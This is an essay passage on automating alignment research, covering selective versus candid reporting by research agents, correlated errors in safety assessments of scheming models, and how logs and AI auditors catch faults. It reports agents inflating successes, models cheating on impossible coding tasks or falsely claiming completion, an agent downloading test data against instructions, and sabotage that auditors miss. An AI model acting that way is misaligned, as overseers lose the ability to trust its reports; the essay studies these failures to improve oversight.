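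*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but patients may die if it fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may not respond as patients would. Testing a very capable AI system directly would mean giving it real power, which could be catastrophic if it is misaligned.

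Companies that want more capable systems face a milder version of this trade-off. They can start with benchmarks and move on to paid work, where mistakes may lose money or lead to lawsuits but rarely rule out another attempt. They can eventually answer even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is any good, by checking whether the resulting model scores higher. The note claims only that companies can get this feedback fairly safely, not that building such systems is safe.

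Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as writing the code for an experiment does, and fuzzy if experts could reasonably disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though they can't say exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They think one of these is interpreting the proxies that alignment researchers have to rely on, such as honesty tests and the behaviour of weaker models.

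Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of the field. He compares empirical alignment research to sciences such as biology, where people interpret results, make predictions and run further experiments to test them. Such work is harder to evaluate than work measured by a single score, but people have a good record of evaluating it. They have a much weaker record with what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, where the only way to evaluate a claim is to think and argue about it. Alignment includes some conceptual research too, since even a safety case that rests on experiments needs somebody to combine the results into an estimate of risk.

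### How many reported successes are real

Suppose 5% of directions work. The candid researcher plans one test for each direction. The test detects a working direction 80% of the time and gives a false positive for 5% of dead ends.

The selective researcher tries each direction ten times independently and reports the best result. It almost never misses a working direction, but each dead end now has a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Unlike the selective researcher in the original comparison, this one reports false wins, as many of the agents described earlier did.

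| Per 1,000 directions | Candid researcher | Selective researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes reported | 40 | 50 |
| False wins reported | 47.5 | 381 |
| Share of reported successes that are real | 46% | 12% |

The selective researcher can still be faster if each try takes little time, for example if it analyses one training run in ten ways. Because these analyses would all use the same run, they would produce fewer false wins than ten independent tries.

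A 40% false positive rate is within the range that agents have produced. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) tested four agents on finding signals that predict financial returns. In samples that contained no such signal, the agents still reported beating the benchmark 16–44% of the time, depending on the agent. The rate was 8% for a standard statistical test that corrects for multiple comparisons. If 5% of research directions worked and the agents detected all of them, only 11–25% of their reported successes would be real at those rates. Giving the agents a significance level to use reduced false positives, but they also detected fewer real effects. The study covers one kind of financial question, so the rates may be quite different in alignment research.

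False wins matter less if a laboratory can check them. Let the selective researcher take one unit of time per direction and the candid researcher *s* units, and let a conclusive check of one reported success take *V* units. The average time to obtain one confirmed success is then

selective: (1 + 0.431*V*) / 0.05 = 20 + 8.6*V*

candid: (*s* + 0.0875*V*) / 0.04 = 25*s* + 2.2*V*.

The candid researcher comes out ahead if

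*s* < 0.8 + 0.26*V*.

| Time to check one success (*V*) | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 13.7 |

When checks take no time, the candid researcher has to be faster than the selective one to keep up, because its single test misses a fifth of the working directions. A candid researcher that is 1.5 times slower matches the selective one when a check takes about 2.7 times as long as the selective researcher spends on a direction, or about 80 minutes if it spends half an hour. This calculation leaves out the repeated dead ends that failure reports prevent. Including them would let the candid researcher be slower still and keep up.

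Suppose nobody can check a reported success, and the laboratory accepts the first one it gets. The selective researcher reports a first success after 2.3 directions on average, and the candid researcher after 11.4. But the selective researcher's first success is real only 12% of the time, compared with 46% for the candid researcher's. Making either researcher ten times faster brings the first success sooner but doesn't change these percentages.

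A laboratory that has no conclusive check can still ask for replications, which are a good way to catch results that were due to luck. If one of the selective researcher's successes passes a single new test of the kind the candid researcher runs, the chance that it is real rises from 12% to 68%. A second pass raises it to 97%.

As with false nulls, repeating a test doesn't correct a misleading measure. Suppose 5% of the dead ends look like successes in every test because the proxy is wrong about them in the same way each time. Only about half of the successes that survive will be real, however many replications the laboratory requires. This is also true of the candid researcher's successes, and its list of runs will reveal the problem only if some of those runs used a different measure.

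### How errors reach a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment of whether the next model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that the plan could lead a developer to release a dangerous model even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

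1. A safety assessment depends on fuzzy judgements, such as how much a test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour elsewhere.
2. People get some of these judgements systematically wrong. Agents that learn from human approval pick up the same errors, and human reviewers then overlook them.
3. Studies share assumptions and methods, and the agents that carry them out may share weights and training data, so the studies tend to be wrong together.
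4. Anyone who combines the studies as if they were independent will be overconfident, even if no single study overstates its own evidence.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, the developer may release a misaligned system before anyone notices.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests of two models from the first half of 2026 as evidence that agents already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can catch most errors like these fairly easily today. The argument depends on errors becoming harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to check, which is plausible, but these figures cannot establish it.

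The third and fourth steps don't require any agent to make this kind of mistake. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, ten papers each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. If that theory is wrong, none of the ten is good evidence any more.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that, before any studies are run, there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. Each study comes out favourable 80% of the time if the model isn't scheming and 40% of the time if it is. There is also a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw that makes them all come out favourable, whether or not the model is scheming. The table gives the risk of scheming as estimated by a reader who treats the studies as independent and by one who allows for the flaw.

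| Studies the reader sees | Risk, assuming independence | Risk, allowing for a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ten favourable | 0.01% | 5% |
| Eight favourable, two unfavourable | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| The same, with the two unfavourable studies left out | 0.04% | 4% |

A reader who assumes that ten favourable studies are independent will find them overwhelming, but one who realises that a shared flaw would produce the same ten results will still be worried.

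Two unfavourable studies make the second reader much less worried, because they show that this kind of study can produce an unfavourable result. If the researcher leaves them out, the first reader underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, and the second overestimates it by about the same factor. A developer whose model is safe therefore has its own reason to want the unfavourable studies reported.

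Leaving out many failures can make a useless method look well supported. Suppose a safety method has no effect, and each study of it has a 10% chance of coming out favourable anyway. If researchers conduct only ten studies, the chance that all ten are favourable is one in ten billion. If they conduct a hundred, ten will be favourable on average. A reader who sees only ten favourable studies cannot tell whether researchers conducted ten or a hundred.

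Reading fewer papers does not solve the problem, because the reader then has to trust whoever picks them. Bowkis and colleagues propose having agents periodically produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from those studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. That might produce good summaries, but if the original research omits its failures, a summary could omit them too and still get a perfect score.

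### Problems with a gradable outcome

Some alignment problems are much easier to judge. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic lists several areas where researchers have made progress measurable. These include weak-to-strong supervision, which Anthropic's agents worked on, and the alignment of released models, which an auditing agent can test by trying to provoke bad behaviour. For other areas, Leike suggests writing a detailed scoring guide and refining it until agents find it hard to cheat. Models could also replicate the most interesting results many times.

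Checking a result on a gradable problem takes little time, so *V* is small and the faster researcher does better under the formula. Chen and colleagues chose alignment failures with public benchmarks partly for this reason. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning about work that is hard to supervise, and reply that in their experiment they use fixed benchmarks to determine whether a method works.

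The choice of benchmarks still matters. Methods that agents optimised against only one benchmark did not generalise. When agents used several benchmarks, the best methods also beat the untrained model in almost all of the simulated conversations, which the researchers had not used to choose the methods.

Those conversations are a held-out test, which plays no part in developing or choosing a method. Such tests can catch many false wins. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where agents normally choose their final entry by its score on validation data. Choosing by the held-out test score instead raised the share of entries that won medals by 9–13 percentage points. The validation scores were unreliable guides, partly because the agents had used the same data to improve their entries and to choose the final one. Bugs and lucky splits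 of the data can also inflate these scores.

Reusing data may do limited damage in practice. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explains that an agent that keeps consulting the same validation data could in principle overfit its model to those examples. The paper starts from the premise that such overfitting stays small in ordinary machine-learning research, and examines why.

Held-out tests miss errors that carry over to the test data. In the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues found that methods that relied on accidental patterns in the data still scored well on test questions chosen to be different. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. According to Anthropic, this let an agent ignore the teacher altogether. The researchers recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

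A single score can also hide a serious failure. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) describe two candidate models whose overall scores differ by less than the noise. The higher-scoring one fails in the boreal (far northern) regions it was supposed to protect, while the other preserves them. An agent that looks only at the overall score would choose the wrong one. They recommend reviewing evidence of what each candidate changes before accepting it. Similarly, a safety method could make a model more honest on average but less honest in the few situations where a lie does the most harm.

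Researchers can't grade failures they haven't thought to measure. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. These failures could become dangerous in more capable models, they add. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though much of its research on supervising stronger systems focused on them. He expects that once people can no longer understand what models are doing, alignment work will feel like improving a score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust.

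A commenter on Leike's essay questions whether researchers can separate gradable work from the rest. An agent that writes code for a well-defined experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. It makes such judgements throughout the project, so people can't realistically check them all. These judgements include which failures are worth mentioning.

### Whether human research is any better

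People make the same kinds of mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" despite a lack of evidence for it. Physicists gave up the belief because experiments eventually contradicted it. Researchers correct mistakes less reliably in fields with weaker tests, such as psychology, and human alignment researchers also lack a safe, direct test.

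Bowkis and colleagues nonetheless expect automated research to contain more errors that reviewers miss than human research does. Training agents to win human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They produce more work than people can review carefully, their errors are more alike, and they may eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow. These predictions are reasonable, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss errors in automated or human research.

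Carlsmith identifies another advantage of human research. People judge a colleague's work partly by how the colleague produced it, and they often have good reason to believe the colleague was honestly trying to get the right answer. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI agent. A full list of what the agent tried would supply some of that evidence by showing how the agent reached its conclusion.

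One published criticism of Bowkis and colleagues' paper is that it neglects how researchers formulate problems. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, analysts estimated how mortgage defaults were related using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Their calculations were sound within that framework, and combining the same evidence more carefully would not have revealed the danger. If this criticism is right, a complete list of dead ends would not help much either, because every entry would rest on the same formulation of the problem.

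An engineer who tests robots and other physical systems argues that part of the problem is easier than the paper suggests. Engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations a test has covered, and check whether the system behaved acceptably in them, without relying on one overall judgement. The engineer accepts that this does not help with combining correlated evidence, or with a system that behaves differently because it is being measured.

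A third critic argues that the paper exaggerates the danger of overconfidence. People already trust AI-written code less than a careful colleague's code, and the critic expects them to discount AI-generated research in the same way. Millions of papers by agents might then persuade them only as much as thousands by people. On this view, unreliable reports mostly waste effort, because they change readers' beliefs very little.

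In the earlier example, a success from the candid researcher multiplies the odds that a direction works by 16, compared with only 2.5 for a success from the selective researcher. A reader therefore needs about three independent successes from the selective researcher to match one from the candid researcher.

But readers can discount a reported success correctly only if they know how many tries it took. Suppose the two researchers test equally many directions and their reports look alike. Only 17% of all their successes are real, so a sensible reader gives each one a 17% chance of being real. That estimate is slightly too high for the selective researcher, whose successes are real 12% of the time, and far too low for the candid one, whose successes are real 46% of the time.

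## Whether automatic logs remove the trade-off

Readers can discount a lucky success if they know how many tries it took, and software can count the tries without the agent's help. One objection to the comparison is therefore that a laboratory doesn't have to choose between speed and candour if it lets the fast researcher run and has software record the failures.

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic come close to this view. They point out that people usually publish only their successes, whereas automated researchers record "every negative result, every dead-end hyperparameter" by default. They expect these logs to help train later agents and to save the next researcher from repeating the failures. Automatic logging brings *c*, the time that candour adds to each test in the earlier formula, close to zero. Candour then saves time overall as soon as the record prevents any repeated work.

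The log has to survive and reach its readers. Wen and colleagues stored important logs outside the agents' workspaces so that the agents could not delete them by accident. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A laboratory can still read its own logs, so unreleased records mainly limit what laboratories learn from one another's failures.

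### What a log contains

A complete log lists every run with its code, settings and score. If a researcher reports only the best of twenty seeds, the log shows the other nineteen. It also shows whether anyone tested direction A, so a laboratory choosing between A and B no longer has to guess whether A went unreported because it failed or because nobody tried it. Someone has to sort the runs by direction, but a language model can do most of that.

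In the model with ten families of directions, a log that shows what failed but not why provides 55% of the saving that a correct diagnosis of every failure would.

Sometimes the log contains the evidence for a diagnosis, as when a model's updates grow out of control. But someone has to read the log, and an agent that writes its own diagnosis into it may get it wrong. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent running a simulation of atoms. The agent mistook a folder for a file, blamed an error about lost atoms on the heating rate, and went through three errors without revising any of its six hypotheses.

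A log also cannot show the results of experiments that nobody ran. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that much of the evidence against a claim is missing for this reason. They gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find a link between higher vitamin D levels and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods, reporting p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. A log of either session would show a series of reasonable choices, but it would also contain the instruction to reach that result, which is more revealing than any of the choices.

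The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent estimated that the symptom score was 0.0045 points lower for each extra nanomole of vitamin D per litre. The second agent's finding of "no link" was a weak null result, because its confidence interval ran from 0.0050 points lower to 0.0060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. Both logs would contain the relevant numbers, but only a reader who compared them would notice this.

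### How well auditors read logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured how much logs help detect faults in automated research. For each of four kinds of fault, they collected 200 projects by AI research systems, half with the fault and half without. An AI auditor judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. Its overall accuracy rose from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 74%.

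| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of accuracy measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting of results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

With logs, the auditor caught more than twice as large a share of the selective reporting, but it still missed a third of the cases and flagged more than a quarter of the sound projects. If one project in ten were selectively reported, 78% of the auditor's flags would be false alarms, and a project that passed would still have about a 5% chance of being selectively reported. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and the researchers had to insert some of the faults by hand, so these rates are a poor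 guide to what current auditors can do.

Newer auditors do much better at comparing a report with its record. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe a research system that saves every step and version of its code in an ordered set of checkpoints. They took 50 claims from its report on an astronomy problem and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 with the checkpoints, compared with 0.268 from the report alone. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

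The same auditor did less well on the records of two other research systems, whose evidence was harder to find. In one report, the researchers had removed a warning that the system had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. Removing a warning is closer to selective reporting than changing a number is. All three audits missed the removal, although the evidence was in the log, scattered across separate experiments.

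Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors inserted into a paper. Those with the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors, while those who also had the checkpoints and an AI auditor found 3.5. With four people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the checkpoints from that of the auditor. Both tests also used errors that contradicted the record. An auditor could pass every claim in a report even if the experiments were badly designed.

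Good records can also save research time. Queen and colleagues' auditor found that an agent had downloaded test data against instructions, and identified the round when it happened. The team returned to the checkpoint from the end of the fifth round and repeated only the later work.

An AI audit takes little time compared with the research. The 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* took about 1,943 hours to produce and 63 hours to grade, so grading added about 3% to the time. Reliability is a bigger problem than time, given how much two AI judges disagreed about these papers.

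Ordinary software can check some claims for even less. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that searching an agent's files for a reported number accepts 87–95% of unsupported numbers, which makes the search alone nearly useless. Their program also compares the words around the number with the labels in the file. People judged 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to be correctly attributed. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the others were also correct, so a laboratory should not treat an uncertified number as false.

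Deliberate distortion is harder to detect. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that people with full research records could not reliably tell sabotaged work from honest work.

### Getting candour without slowing the researcher

A laboratory can assign other agents the explaining and checking that automatic logs don't provide, so that the researcher keeps its speed. Those agents still use part of the budget. If the budget covers ten agents and three do this work, seven are left to search.

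A separate agent can write the failure records, as in Wang's system. This agent does not see the researcher's account of how close it came to succeeding. It must choose from fixed lists whether the implementation or the method failed, whether the failure is local or general, and whether the result contradicts the idea or is inconclusive. These choices record the scope of the failure, which a log does not. A record of three failures took about 27,000 tokens, less than half as many per failure as a record of one, so waiting to summarise several together saves tokens. The researcher loses no time if it can work on another direction meanwhile.

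The evidence that records help later agents comes from small tests, and Wang did not check whether the agent that failed would have written worse records. But companies can use the arrangement in practice. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommender system in which an evaluation agent assigns every discarded or inconclusive experiment a cause, such as a bug or harm to another measure. It files the record under the affected users and part of the system, so that other agents can find it before they propose a similar change.

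Records of dead ends should link to the automatic log instead of replacing it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that agents on two simulated tasks learned more from failed runs than from successful ones. But when the agents received only short lessons drawn from failures, the rate at which memory made their results worse reached just over 9%. A link to the log lets an agent check the evidence for a lesson before applying it.

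A laboratory can also require a written plan before each run, stating what the researcher expects and what result would count as failure. A reader cannot recover this information from a score. A plan that takes two minutes to write adds 7% to a half-hour run and 0.3% to a ten-hour run. In the project behind *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), every paid experiment had a dated plan that set out in advance the consequences of null and adverse results. The paper reports two outcomes the researchers had hoped to avoid. This shows that such plans can work, though we cannot tell from one project how much they changed the reporting.

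Some comparative evidence supports stricter requirements. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that specifies the implementation, comparisons and files required at each stage. In their audit, 3.6–16.7% of the system's claims did not match the underlying sources, code or experiments, depending on the task and the kind of mismatch. Three other systems had higher mismatch rates in every comparison. The system also keeps a detailed map of its evidence, so the stage requirements may explain only part of its advantage.

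Plans that fix too much can slow research badly. When Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, their agents made much less progress. Many sensible-sounding ideas failed, and the agents wasted computing on them that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. It is safer to register one test at a time and let the agent choose the next one freely. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which concerns studies with agents as participants, likewise argues that registration should leave researchers free to explore while making the search visible.

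*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a lighter form of registration, in which an agent records how likely it thinks a hypothesis is before testing it and again after seeing the evidence. The initial estimates were similar for hypotheses that were later supported and those that were later refuted, which suggests the agent was not just confirming its first guesses. However, the agent still makes the estimates itself, and it can revise them in the wrong direction if it misreads a test.

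During a run, people can question a copy of the agent, as Arcadia's team did in its check-ins, without taking time from the agent doing the research. The laboratory still pays for the computing the copy uses. The evidence on such check-ins consists of a few case studies, and an agent can lie or misjudge its own motives, so its answers are most useful alongside the log. If an agent describes careful research but the log contains ten nearly identical submissions, a person should look more closely.

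Finally, a laboratory can assign agents to refute results. Fa and Culjak argue that if agents need almost no resources to produce analyses, they need just as few to try to refute them. They cite POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests to try to disprove a hypothesis while controlling the rate of false positives. It validated hypotheses about as well as biologists with doctoral-level training, in a fraction of the time. But POPPER only analyses existing data, and an agent that has to train new models to refute a claim needs as much computing as any other researcher.

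Refuting agents also take up people's time. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes their use in economic theory, warns that they raise false alarms that a person has to sort through. It also warns that a claim may survive because the agent that proposed it and the agent that attacked it make the same mistake. Using a different model for the attack might help.

Laboratories usually aim such attacks at successes, but they could also have an agent try to make a reported dead end work. Doing this for every failure would roughly double the number of runs and cancel the entire saving from a bare list. The extra runs make more sense when a failure has led researchers to drop a whole family of directions. A single working example would have refuted the agent's conclusion that the detector was impossible.

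### More records than anyone can read

Suppose a session like Arcadia's produces 200 submissions, 20 of them selective, and an auditor has the same error rates as the one Luo and colleagues tested. The auditor would flag about 62 submissions, 49 of them wrongly, and miss seven of the selective ones. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than ten hours to check the flags. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes judging research records by whether they reduce the work of review, since reviewers may ignore one more file.

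People's expectations also affect what they look for in the logs. Arcadia's researchers suspect that someone who has an impression of a session will ask an AI system to search the logs for evidence of it. The error can go either way, and a researcher who had written off one of their sessions missed some real work in it. Reading a random sample avoids this problem. A sample of 20 submissions from the same 200 has an 89% chance of including at least one selective submission and takes a little over three hours to read, though the reader still has to recognise the selective reporting.

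Some logs are complete but unreadable, because agents drift into private shorthand during long sessions. Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to keep their work understandable. A laboratory could also test an agent's description of an experiment by asking another agent to repeat the experiment from it, which is practical when runs are short. Visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

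Other agents can read far more than people can, but they do not always act on what they read. Chandran and colleagues attribute their agents' repeated mistakes partly to limited working memory and the lack of a lasting record of failures between runs. A better log would not stop the agents from finding reasons to try again.

### What the agent still has to report

Suppose both researchers log every run, and the candid one also explains its failures. If the failures have nothing in common, the explanations save no tests and the log removes the trade-off completely. In the model with ten families, a researcher that correctly diagnoses one failure in five can spend about twice as long on each direction as one that only keeps a log, without falling behind. This assumes that nobody else can work out the causes from the log, so the advantage of explaining failures shrinks as the agents that write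 failure records improve.

Some information is recorded only if the researcher writes it down. A log may record that an agent ran two seeds and stopped, but not whether it stopped because the idea looked hopeless, the budget ran out, or something else looked better. Only the first is a reason for others to avoid the direction. The agent may also have noticed an odd result and not pursued it, or suspected that the baseline was weak. Writing this down takes a sentence or two per direction, so even a very fast researcher has time to do it.

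Making a test fair takes much longer than recording its result. If a research direction needs eighteen seeds or a better baseline before anyone can call it a dead end, some agent has to do those runs, and automatic logging does not make them faster.
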